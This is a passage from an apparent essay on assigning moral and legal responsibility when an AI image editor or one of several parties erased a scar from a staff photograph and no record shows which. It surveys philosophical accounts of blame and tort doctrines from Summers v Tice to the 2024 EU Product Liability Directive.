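The last of these gaps probably existed at the client whichever hypothesis is true, because nobody there seems to have thought to check faces. The client can close it without new evidence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that culpability gaps matter because, when people can regularly avoid blame, they have less incentive to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation. The deniers do not address this argument.

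In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher defends some responsibility gaps. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and they weigh heavily on whoever has to choose. Handing such a decision to a machine can spare people that burden, but only if society accepts that nobody will be to blame for the result. The argument may hold for a hospital with too few beds, but it doesn't apply to the photograph, because no one faced a painful choice about the scar and leaving it alone would have wronged nobody.

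### Responsibility for everyone by default

In *Faultless responsibility*, Luciano Floridi (2016) considers harms that arise when many harmless actions combine. He proposes holding everyone who causally contributed fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, and releasing anyone who can show they weren't involved. The aim is to prevent such harms, since people who know in advance that they will all answer for a bad outcome have a reason to restrain themselves and each other.

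Two Dutch cases show when this makes sense. In 1948, the Dutch Supreme Court considered three cyclists riding side by side where traffic rules allowed only two. It held all three fully responsible, because any of them could easily have fixed the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others on a river where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

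Floridi's proposal suits the case of the scar that faded in stages. When the maker is unknown, the outcome depends mostly on his exception for people who weren't involved. An editor whose returned file still shows the scar is cleared at once, which is a good reason to keep returned files. But a freelancer who innocently deleted old folders before the complaint has no such proof, while a platform with a records department probably does. The rule would then put the burden on the party with the worst records, without any evidence that it altered the picture.

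Floridi accepts that his rule can be unfair. He answers that some responsibility is simply tragic, and that the rule is less unfair if everyone knows it beforehand. The second answer works only if the client told the freelancer at the start that missing files would count against them. Floridi also allows responsibility to vary with how easily each agent could have avoided the outcome. On that basis the client resembles the cyclists, because it can replace the picture in minutes. The freelancer can't change anything on the client's page, so they are closer to the first three boats.

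### When a company decides and none of its members does

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible, provided it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls what it does. Their main reason for not reducing this to the responsibility of the members is a puzzle about voting.

Suppose three of the client's employees review the portrait. Company policy is to publish it if the retouching was purely technical, the person pictured agreed to it, and the face is still a fair likeness. The reviewers vote on each point.

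| Reviewer | Purely technical? | Person agreed? | Fair likeness? | Own conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Don't publish |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Don't publish |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Don't publish |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy requires publication |

The company publishes a picture although each of its three reviewers can truthfully say that they opposed publication and followed the procedure. Pettit infers that the company can be responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss this situation in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* under Pettit's name for it, "the problem of no hands", and think he reaches his conclusion too quickly. The example supports their doubt, because two reviewers voted that the employee had agreed, which was a question of fact. If neither asked the employee, both were careless, and we can identify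 two responsible individuals by following Thompson's advice to describe the outcome narrowly.

List and Pettit's conditions also imply that the client can't blame "the pipeline" as a whole. The client and the platform are companies with procedures for making decisions, but the editor, the client and the platform have no such procedure as a group and never decided anything jointly. The pipeline is therefore not an agent, and holding it responsible amounts to holding several separate parties responsible without saying what each is responsible for.

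### Holding a group to account for one member's act

Now suppose the client removed the scar. The change came from an account that four people in the marketing team share, and none of them admits to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* sets out the general question of how to hold a group responsible for harm that only a few members caused without being unjust to the others.

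There is a decent case for holding the whole team responsible. All four accepted a shared login for convenience, and with it the risk that nobody could later tell which of them had used it. They are also the only people who can find out what happened. If the team has to answer for the picture together, the three innocent members have a reason to ask questions, and everyone has a reason to want separate accounts.

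But punishing all four would punish three people for something they didn't do. Each member has a 25 per cent chance of being responsible, far below any standard of proof. The threat may not work either, because the guilty member can stay silent and let colleagues bear three-quarters of the penalty. Careful employees also learn that being careful doesn't protect them from punishment, just as paying for a ticket wouldn't protect the rodeo's spectators if the organisers could sue them all.

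How much weight each side deserves depends on the burden placed on the team. It is fair to ask all four to help with the inquiry, apologise on behalf of the department and give up the shared login, because these are reasonable things to ask even of an innocent member. A formal warning or a public accusation implies wrongdoing, so it requires evidence about the individual. Sharing the login was itself blameworthy, and the client can criticise each of the four for it.

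These arguments don't extend to the editor, the client and the platform as a group. The freelancer had no say in how the platform processed pictures and no access to its records, so the three did not jointly decide to take the risk.

### Does shared credit mean shared blame?

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many‑hands problem of generative‑AI outputs*, argue that every AI-generated picture is the product of a collective that can include the user, the AI system and the people whose work trained it. Each member's share of the credit depends on factors such as how much difference the contribution made, how much control and originality it involved, and how directly it shaped the result. Someone who types "cat on a mat" and takes the first picture has a weaker claim than the image model, but an artist who refines the composition over many attempts may deserve most of the credit,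 with the model little more than a tool.

Blame for the missing scar doesn't divide in the same proportions as credit. Thousands of photographers whose pictures of unmarked cheeks trained the model made some difference to the smooth cheek. They may deserve a little credit for the model's portraits, but they deserve no blame because they had no idea what anyone would do with their pictures. A manager who approved the portrait without opening it contributed nothing creative but may deserve quite a lot of blame. Blame requires knowledge, or a failure to find out, and the features that Khosrowi and colleagues use to measure credit don't include either.

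Khosrowi and colleagues find it implausible to hold a user responsible when an innocent prompt produces images full of racist stereotypes. They think developers rarely create any particular picture but are responsible for a system's general tendencies, because developers can steer it away from harmful kinds of output. They set aside later edits to generated pictures, and the staff photograph was taken with a camera, but the same division makes sense there. The developer is responsible for how often the tool removes scars, and the editor is responsible for the change to this face, provided they could have seen it.

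Khosrowi and colleagues treat control as a fixed sum, so whatever control the user gives up goes to the AI system. This describes well how the cheek became smooth, but giving the system a share of the control does not close a gap in responsibility. The system has no intentions and can't apologise, so its share of the control doesn't become a share of the blame that anyone could act on.

Ordinary people also seem to treat credit and blame differently. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge users who had produced helpful or harmful text. Participants generally gave more credit to users whose language model was trained on their own earlier writing than to users of a standard model. The type of model did not significantly affect blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people who had used either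 kind of model more than people who had written the harmful text unaided. The study asked only about the user, but it suggests that a freelancer can't count on saying "I used AI" to reduce the blame.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a complex automated system, a human operator who had little control may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the automation that had left them poorly prepared to take over.

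An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) supports part of this. Participants read about crashes in which a car driven jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. When software removes a scar without being asked, there are often two mistakes, because the editor also missed the change. If people judge photographs as they judge cars, they will place less blame on the software and its maker in such cases.

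The freelancer is the obvious crumple zone in the invented case because they are a named person who sat at a keyboard, while the others are companies. According to an article published by AIhub, people in this position also do constant corrective work, and others credit the resulting reliability to the AI. A retoucher who has fixed fifty of the program's errors gets no credit for that work but takes all the blame for the one that got through. Police officers who sign Draft One reports are in a similar position when nobody has kept the first draft.

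Not everyone close to a machine is a crumple zone, though. An editor with a warning about changed faces, time to check and the original open in another window had real control, so blaming them doesn't misplace responsibility.

People's judgements also depend on how the work is organised. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) studied responsibility among several agents, building on a measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. In that measure, a person's responsibility is 1 ÷ (1 + N), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before that person's action decided the outcome. If two people at the client must both approve a picture, and both approve the altered one, either could have stopped it alone, so N is 0 and each scores 1. If one approval is enough and both give it, neither could have stopped it unless the other had refused, so N is 1 and each scores one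 half. Lagnado and colleagues found that people also consider how essential a contribution seemed beforehand.

The measure concerns causal responsibility, which Lagnado and colleagues warn doesn't automatically become blame. But it shows a weakness in adding approvals. If a portrait needs just one approval and five people approve it, each scores only one fifth, and each may feel that checking the face was someone else's job.

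### Taking responsibility without fault

Bernard Williams's "Moral Luck" (1976) describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something no bystander feels, because he did it. Williams called this agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to console the driver, but they would think less of him if he shrugged off the death as easily as a spectator might.

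A freelance editor whose software erased the scar through no carelessness of their own would have some reason for agent-regret, on a much smaller scale than the lorry driver's. But unlike the driver, who knows that he hit the child, the editor knows only that their session is the most likely place for the change. The editor can still sincerely say, "I don't know whether this happened in my program. If it did, I'm sorry, and I'll restore the picture for free." This admits no fault and helps the employee more than a denial would.

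Susan Wolf (2001) developed Williams's observation into an account of a virtue. She thought that a good person accepts somewhat more responsibility for the consequences of their actions than justice strictly demands, as a generous person gives more than they owe. David Enoch (2012) went further and held that taking responsibility can change the moral situation. Parents, for example, can take responsibility for damage their child has done, although they weren't responsible for it before. Sometimes they ought to, but they have to do it themselves. Goetze (2022) applies a related idea to AI, arguing that people can be vicariously responsible for what an autonomous system does even when no human is to blame for it.

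These ideas give the employee what the accident theory left out, and they apply most strongly to the client. The client commissioned the retouching, chose the platform, published the picture and employs the person in it. It ought to take responsibility for the picture whether or not anyone there made a mistake. On Enoch's account, the client can't take responsibility on the freelancer's behalf. If it writes "our editor takes full responsibility" without asking the editor, it is accusing the editor.

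The virtue can also be abused, because the people most willing to accept responsibility aren't always the ones who should. A freelancer who depends on the client for work may apologise for something the platform did. Thompson observes that leaders who ritually "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for whoever was responsible. If the client's director apologises to the employee, the director should therefore explain in the same letter what the client does and doesn't know about the removal, and promise to correct the account if somebody later comes forward.

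## Legal liability when the maker stays unknown

An apology and a restored picture may not cover what the employee has lost. Suppose she proves a loss of €10,000 and sues everyone who might have removed the scar: the editor, the developer of the editor's software, the client and the platform. No more records turn up. (She may also have a claim against the client simply for publishing the picture, but that depends on the client's role, not on who made the change.)

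### The ordinary rule

A claimant normally has to prove that a particular defendant's wrongdoing caused the harm. In England this means showing that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips accepted that this test makes some defendants pay for damage they didn't cause and lets others avoid liability for damage they did.

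After the model test, there is a 42 per cent chance that the editor asked for the removal, a 42 per cent chance that the software did it unrequested, and an 8 per cent chance each for the client and the platform. None of these is above 50 per cent, so the employee loses against all four defendants, even if everyone agrees that one of them removed the scar.

Before giving up, her lawyer would look for a different allegation, such as the editor's failure to check the finished portrait. There is an 84 per cent chance that the scar disappeared in the editor's session. If a careful editor would have compared the portrait with the original, this editor was at fault whether they asked for the change or missed it. A court that accepted that the editor owed the employee this duty could order the editor to pay the full €10,000 under the ordinary rule, without deciding what the editor typed.

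This argument fails if the change was too slight for a careful editor to notice. The rest of the section assumes the change was that slight, so the editor is liable only for a removal they requested and the developer only for an unrequested one. The employee then needs an exception to the ordinary rule.

### Two careless hunters

On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two men, Tice and Simonson. A bird flew up between them, and Tice and Simonson both fired at it in Summers's direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Both shooters used 12-gauge shotguns and the same size of shot, and the trial court couldn't tell whose pellet had hit his eye.

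In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men had been careless towards Summers, and he couldn't show which one had injured him. The Supreme Court of California held each man liable for all the damage unless he could show that he hadn't caused it. If Summers had been required to identify the right one, both could have escaped liability, and he would have received nothing. The judges added that defendants are usually in a far better position than the victim to show who caused an injury.

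Lawyers call this alternative liability. In this case liability was also joint and several, which means the victim can collect the whole sum from any liable defendant, who must then try to recover shares from the others.

The rule fits the photograph only if everyone who may have removed the scar was careless. The editor may have been careless, and so may the developer if it sold a portrait tool without testing for unrequested changes. The client was careless if somebody cropped the picture with a generative program and didn't look at the result. But the platform probably did nothing wrong if it had warned users that its processing smooths small details and it treated this picture like any other. In that case the scar may have disappeared through no one's carelessness, and the argument from *Summers* fails.

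### Making the people in the room explain

Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in 1939 and woke up with a pain near his right shoulder, which later developed into paralysis and muscle wasting. He sued the doctors, the nurses and the owner of the hospital. Because he had been unconscious, he couldn't say who had hurt him or how.

The patient in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the type of accident. It normally applies only if one defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. The Supreme Court of California relaxed that condition and required everyone who had had control of the patient or the instruments to explain what had happened. The judges expected that some defendants might clear themselves, but at the new trial the defendants testified that they had seen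 nothing that could have caused the injury. The trial judge held them liable, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in 1949.

Like Ybarra, the employee didn't see the harm happen, and the other parties hold nearly all the evidence. But a shoulder injury during an appendix operation strongly suggests that somebody was careless, while software can remove a scar from a photograph even when everybody takes reasonable care. The hospital staff also worked together on a patient in their charge, whereas the editor and the platform may never have heard of each other. The judges limited their decision to unconscious patients under medical treatment.

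A blameless defendant with records can avoid liability under this approach, but a freelancer who honestly doesn't know what happened is in the same position as the nurses in Ybarra. The decision is therefore more useful to the employee as an argument for making each party disclose its records than as a basis for making them all pay.

### Liability by market share

Judith Sindell developed a bladder tumour and precancerous growths after her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone marketed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could find out which company had made her mother's pills. Her appeal involved only five of the companies.

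In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California found that *Summers* didn't help Sindell, because both hunters had been in court, while the company that made her mother's pills might not have been among the five defendants. The majority instead allowed her to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

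Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company could now have to pay even though it was much more likely than not that it had nothing to do with the injury. The majority answered that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. This depends on having many claimants. A company with a tenth of the market pays too much to nine of every ten claimants and too little to the tenth, so its total bill comes out about right. The staff photograph is a single dispute, so no later cases can balance out the errors.

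Dividing liability by market share also works only if the products are interchangeable. Each DES pill carried the same risk, but image editors differ in how often they remove scars, so a tool with 60 per cent of the market may be responsible for far fewer than 60 per cent of the missing scars. The nearest AI equivalent would be one image model that many apps offer under different names. Even then, the company that made the model would usually be easy to find, so the claimant could sue it directly.

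The majority also discussed *Hall v. E. I. Du Pont* (1972), a federal case about 13 children injured by blasting caps. The six defendants made up almost the entire American blasting-cap industry. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, the burden of proof would shift to the companies. The employee could try the same two-step argument to get around a blameless platform. She would first prove, with 84 per cent probability, that either the editor or the developer was responsible, and then ask the court to make each of them show that it was the other. But the federal court relied on the companies' joint control of the risk, including through a trade association, whereas an editor and a software company have only a licence agreement in common.

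### Asbestos and the English exception

Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after the victim breathed in the dust. Many victims worked for several employers who failed to protect them, and medical science can't identify which employer's dust caused the cancer. Under the ordinary rule each employer could blame the others, so the victims' claims failed.

The House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) created an exception that let a victim recover damages from an employer who might not have caused the victim's disease. Lord Bingham set out six conditions, including that every employer had breached its duty, that the court could rule out any cause other than asbestos at work, and that the limits of science prevented the victim from proving whose asbestos had caused the disease.

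Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords had to decide how far the exception went. Mr Barker had breathed in asbestos while working for two companies and while self-employed as a plasterer, when he failed to take proper care of himself. Lord Hoffmann thought it shouldn't matter whether the other possible source was a wrongdoer, an innocent party, a natural cause or the victim. A blameless platform would therefore not defeat the employee's claim.

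Two other limits probably would. Lord Hoffmann required the competing causes to have worked in the same way, so in his example the exception wouldn't apply to a lung cancer that might have come from asbestos or from smoking. He also relied on *Wilsher* (1988), in which a negligent doctor gave a premature baby too much oxygen. The oxygen was one of five possible causes of the baby's eye disease, and the claim failed. If the editor's software and the client's software both regenerated the face with similar models, they arguably worked in the same way, but a platform that blurred the scar by shrinking the picture worked differently.

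The other limit is that *Fairchild* concerned a gap in scientific knowledge, whereas the employee lacks proof because nobody kept a file. Lord Rodger described the exception as a response to cases in which proof was inherently impossible, and the judges worried that it would displace the ordinary rule. An English court would probably refuse to extend it to a lost email attachment.

#### How much each employer pays

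The House of Lords also had to decide how much Corus owed. When several wrongdoers contribute to one injury that can't be divided, each is normally liable for the whole sum. Lord Hoffmann thought this was fair for people who had caused harm, but not for people who only might have. He compared the risk to a raffle, in which buying more tickets gives a larger chance of winning. He thought each employer should pay according to the probability that it caused the disease, an approach called proportional liability.

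Proportional liability was bad news for victims whose former employers had gone bankrupt. In one of the cases decided together with Mr Barker's, two insolvent companies with insolvent insurers accounted for 83.22 per cent of the period of exposure, so the family would have been left with less than 17 per cent of the damages. Within three months of the decision, Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which made every liable employer responsible for the full amount in mesothelioma cases.

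*Sienkiewicz* shows how severe that can be. The company's asbestos increased Enid Costello's exposure by 18 per cent over what she breathed in from the general environment. The company was responsible for only about 15 per cent of her total exposure (18 ÷ 118), but it had to pay full damages.

Proportional liability remains the rule for some other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man died of lung cancer after several employers exposed him to asbestos. The trial judge made each defendant pay in proportion to how much it had increased the risk, and the Court of Appeal rejected the family's argument that each was liable for the full amount.

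### The German rule and a European model

Under section 830 of the German Civil Code, if several people were involved and nobody can establish whose act caused the damage, each of them is responsible for it. Section 840 makes them jointly and severally liable.

The courts interpret the sentence narrowly. Each person must have acted in a way that would make them liable if the claimant could prove causation, and one of them must have caused the damage. The rule therefore does not apply if a blameless platform may have removed the scar or if the victim may have caused the damage. The two-step argument from the blasting-cap case would be harder to make in Germany, because judges there must normally be certain enough of a fact to have no reasonable doubt in practice. An 84 per cent chance that it was one of two people probably isn't enough.

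The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a model text that a group of legal scholars published in 2005, take the opposite approach but bind no court. Article 3:103 applies when several activities could each have caused the damage alone and it is uncertain which one did. It treats each activity as a cause "to the extent corresponding to the likelihood" that it caused the damage. If one of those activities was a blameless platform's, the claim can still proceed, but the claimant has nobody to sue for the platform's share. Under article 3:106, the victim also bears the share that corresponds to possible causes within their own sphere.

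### The €10,000 claim under each rule

The table uses the probabilities as they stood after the model test but before the sharpening prompt came to light. Joint and several liability would apply under *Summers* or section 830 if all four defendants were at fault. Proportional liability would apply under article 3:103, or under *Barker* if a court extended it.

| Rule | Editor | Developer | Client | Platform | The employee receives |
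| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rule | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to €10,000 | Up to €10,000 | Up to €10,000 | Up to €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Proportional liability | €4,202 | €4,202 | €798 | €798 | €10,000 |
| Proportional liability, with client and platform blameless | €4,202 | €4,202 | €0 | €0 | €8,404 |

She can demand the whole sum from any defendant she chooses, but the second row doesn't mean that she can collect €40,000. She will probably choose the platform, because it has the most money. If the final shares followed the probabilities, the platform would then have to recover €9,202 from the others. National rules, however, often divide the final bill according to blame.

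The two kinds of liability differ most when somebody can't pay. If the freelancer is bankrupt and uninsured, the employee still gets €10,000 under joint and several liability, but the other three, companies that probably did nothing, have to cover the freelancer's share. Under proportional liability she gets €5,798 and bears the rest of the loss herself.

Proportional liability also guarantees a wrong result in a single dispute, because the one party of the four that removed the scar pays too little and the other three pay for something they didn't do. A supporter would reply that the ordinary rule is no better, because it lets the party that removed the scar keep the whole €10,000. The ordinary rule also gives whoever holds the best evidence more reason to hide it, since no defendant pays anything while the probability against each is below 50 per cent.

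Finding the saved prompt would raise the probability that the removal was unrequested to 67 per cent. Under the ordinary rule, the developer would then have to pay the full €10,000, provided that the employee could also show that the developer was at fault or that its product was legally defective. Under proportional liability, the developer would owe about €6,700. One line in a chat history could therefore raise the employee's compensation under the ordinary rule from nothing to the full €10,000, even if somebody had tampered with that line.

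### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The developer is the defendant that the employee knows least about, and proving carelessness in the design of an AI model is expensive. Product liability removes the need for that proof, because the maker of a defective product pays for certain types of damage even if it took care. The European Union replaced its 1985 rules with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products first marketed after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, and was corrected in May 2026). The older rules still apply to anything marketed earlier, so the new directive probably doesn't cover a program that the editor has used for years. A later update that substantially modifies the program may change this.

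The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product. Its recitals include AI systems and cloud programs, and treat their developers as manufacturers, but exclude information such as the content of media files. The editing program is therefore a product but the altered photograph isn't, and neither the editor nor the client becomes a manufacturer by passing the photograph on. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a freelancer runs a model supplied this way on their own computer, there may be no manufacturer to sue, although a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

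#### What counts as damage

The biggest obstacle for the employee is the list of damage in article 6, which covers "only" the following:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes

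The Directive's list of compensable damage does not include harm to reputation. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not trigger liability by themselves either. If the employee's €10,000 in harm consists of a lost promotion and embarrassment, she apparently has no claim under the Directive, however strong the evidence against the developer. She would have to rely on national law on personality rights, data protection or defamation, which the Directive leaves in place.

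The position changes if the published picture made her ill. The recitals require psychological harm that a doctor has recognised and certified, that affects the person's general state of health, and that could require therapy. Someone who developed depression after her employer's website showed her without a scar from a serious accident could meet that test. She could then recover her therapy costs and lost earnings, and compensation for suffering if national law allows it.

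The data category doesn't cover a staff photograph, because the photograph serves a professional purpose. It could cover a private person's loss if an app overwrote the only copy of a family portrait with a smoothed version. If a backup exists, there is normally no material loss.

Defectiveness is another obstacle. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the recitals distinguish this from fitness for use. A portrait tool that removes scars unasked works badly, but a court may not consider it unsafe. The case would be much stronger if software removed a tumour from a medical scan, because the error could injure a patient.

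If the employee gets past both obstacles, the recitals favour her. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the developer can't escape liability by stating in the manual that faces may change. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This largely closes Matthias's gap, at least for compensation, because the developer pays even if nobody could have predicted what the tool would do to this face. The developer does have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but member states can restrict that defence.

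#### Disclosure and presumptions

Under article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The recitals allow the court to require new documents that compile existing information, so the developer might have to produce a readable summary of the editor's session from its logs, or the results of its tests on scarred faces. These rules don't cover third parties, so the employee couldn't use them against a platform she hadn't sued under the Directive.

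The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but article 10 offers several shortcuts. A court must presume that the product is defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after an order
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

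The second situation includes products that lack the logging functions required by law. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

They are less useful than they seem when the maker is unknown. They help to show that a program was defective or that its defect caused the damage, but the employee must first connect the program with the picture. If the platform's processing may have blurred the scar, an obvious malfunction in the editor's software does little to show that the software altered the picture. The word "likely" might help her, since a 42 per cent chance could count as likely in ordinary speech. But the articles don't define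 the word, and national courts will have to decide whether it means more than 50 per cent.

#### Naming the supplier and sharing the bill

If the injured person can't identify a manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor of the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within one month becomes liable itself. The same applies to some online marketplaces, if they make it look to an average consumer as though they supply the product.

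This rule covers only the supply chain of the editing software, so it helps to find who sold the software but doesn't oblige the client to reveal who retouched the staff photograph. If it also applied to altered pictures, it would be very effective for the photograph, because each party would have to say within a month where it got the file or be liable for the alteration.

When two or more companies are liable under the Directive for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. If the editing program contains another company's image model and the model is defective, the employee can sue both companies. The developer is just as liable if someone else's failure contributed to the damage, so it can't reduce the compensation it owes by arguing that the editor should have checked the face. It also can't limit its liability to the injured person by contract. These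 rules don't apply to the editor and the client, because they neither made nor supplied the program.

Injured people have three years to start proceedings, counted from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. Two years spent finding out which program altered a picture therefore don't count toward the three. A general limit of ten years also runs from when the product came onto the market.

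#### Which countries have adopted it

Member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found draft laws in about a third of them. By August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands closest to adoption. Seven had started work but not published a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

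The delay matters because a directive doesn't normally create obligations between private parties until a state adopts it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, the employee could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but she couldn't sue the developer on the Directive alone. The national versions may also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

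### The AI Liability Directive that never arrived

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have covered some claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, including those against people who use AI and, depending on national law, those for harm to dignity or privacy. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

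The proposal would have given the employee in the staff photograph only limited help. It would have allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output, but she would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. She can't do that because she doesn't know whose software removed the scar. The proposal's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and a portrait editor is very unlikely to be one. Fault-based claims now depend on the national rules described above.

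### When somebody destroyed the records

Courts have long drawn adverse inferences, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them in court, so the chief justice told the jury to assume that they had been the finest that would fit the setting.

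American federal courts apply a stricter test to electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers information that a party should have kept because it expected litigation, but lost by failing to take reasonable steps. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair it. The judge can presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it.

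The preservation letter therefore also helps distinguish routine deletion from deletion that may justify an adverse inference. A freelancer who cleared out old folders before anyone complained did nothing wrong and shouldn't face that inference, but one who deletes the working file the day after receiving the letter may. The client is equally responsible for keeping its own copy of the file the editor returned.

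An inference from deletion also needs precise wording. Suppose, for illustration, that an editor who had asked for the removal would delete the file after the letter 60 per cent of the time, and that anyone else would do so 10 per cent of the time. The deletion would raise the chance of a requested removal from 42 to 81 per cent. But an editor whose software removed the scar unasked may also delete the file out of embarrassment. If that editor would also do so 60 per cent of the time, a requested removal and an unrequested one would each have a probability of about 48 per cent. The deletion would then be strong evidence that the change happened in the session, but it would not help show whether anybody asked for it.

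#### Records that nobody made

Axon originally designed Draft One not to save the first draft. The usual rules on destroyed evidence hardly apply, because no one destroyed anything after a dispute began.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a California case, suggests another approach. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning of this, though the law required one or the other. No one saw what happened. Because a lifeguard would also have been a witness, the court required the motel to prove that its failure to provide either hadn't caused the deaths. The Supreme Court of California declined to apply this reasoning to the DES companies, since the evidence had disappeared mainly through the passage of time. A missing log is more like the missing lifeguard if the law required the log, as California law now does for AI-written police reports.

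In *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), Ariel Porat and Alex Stein argued that carelessly depriving someone of evidence they need is itself a harm, which they called evidential damage. They thought the wrongdoer should compensate the victim for the lost chance of proving the case. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a more practical version. If a producer failed to equip a product with reasonable logging, or refused the victim access to the logs, the court should presume whatever the missing information would have proved.

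These proposals would give toolmakers a reason to keep records, but their effect depends on who should have kept them. It seems fair to hold the missing draft against Axon, which sold the product and decided what it would store. The same presumption would be unfair to an officer who used the program as instructed and had no way to save a draft automatically. It would be harder still to justify against a freelancer who works on a laptop and has no legal duty to log anything.

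### Provider or user?

Even when evidence shows which AI tool made the change, a court may have to divide responsibility between the company that provides it and the person who used it. Several recent rulings have dealt with this question, though none involved an edited portrait.

On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled in favour of GEMA, the German music rights society, after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the output, but the court disagreed because the prompts were simple and the company's choices about training and design had determined the result. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered AI-generated pictures that contained Getty's watermarks. Stability also argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. The judge replied that only the company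 that trained the model could control whether it learned to reproduce the watermarks, but she found only limited trade mark infringement.

Both courts asked who controlled the feature that did the harm. Under that test, the developer would be responsible for the altered photograph if the editor typed "brighten the face", because the editor asked for brightness and the model also smoothed the cheek. If the editor typed "remove the scar", the editor chose the harmful feature. The law professor Gerhard Wagner similarly argues that liability for autonomous machines should shift towards manufacturers as users lose control of what the machines do.

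Courts have also ruled for providers. In May 2025, a Georgia court dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement, but the journalist had seen warnings about errors, soon established that the statement was false, and never published it. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a user's claim over false information a chatbot had given about a university. The court treated the chatbot as a service and not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault, and the court found that the company had taken reasonable precautions.

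The Georgia and Hangzhou courts gave warnings more weight than the EU Directive does. A developer that tells users to check faces could therefore be in a strong legal position in one country and a weak one in another, even if the picture and the tool are the same.

The courts in all four cases also knew roughly what the user had typed. In the staff photograph dispute, the prompt may be missing or come from a party with a reason to edit it. A court can't apply a rule that assigns responsibility according to the prompt if it doesn't have the prompt.

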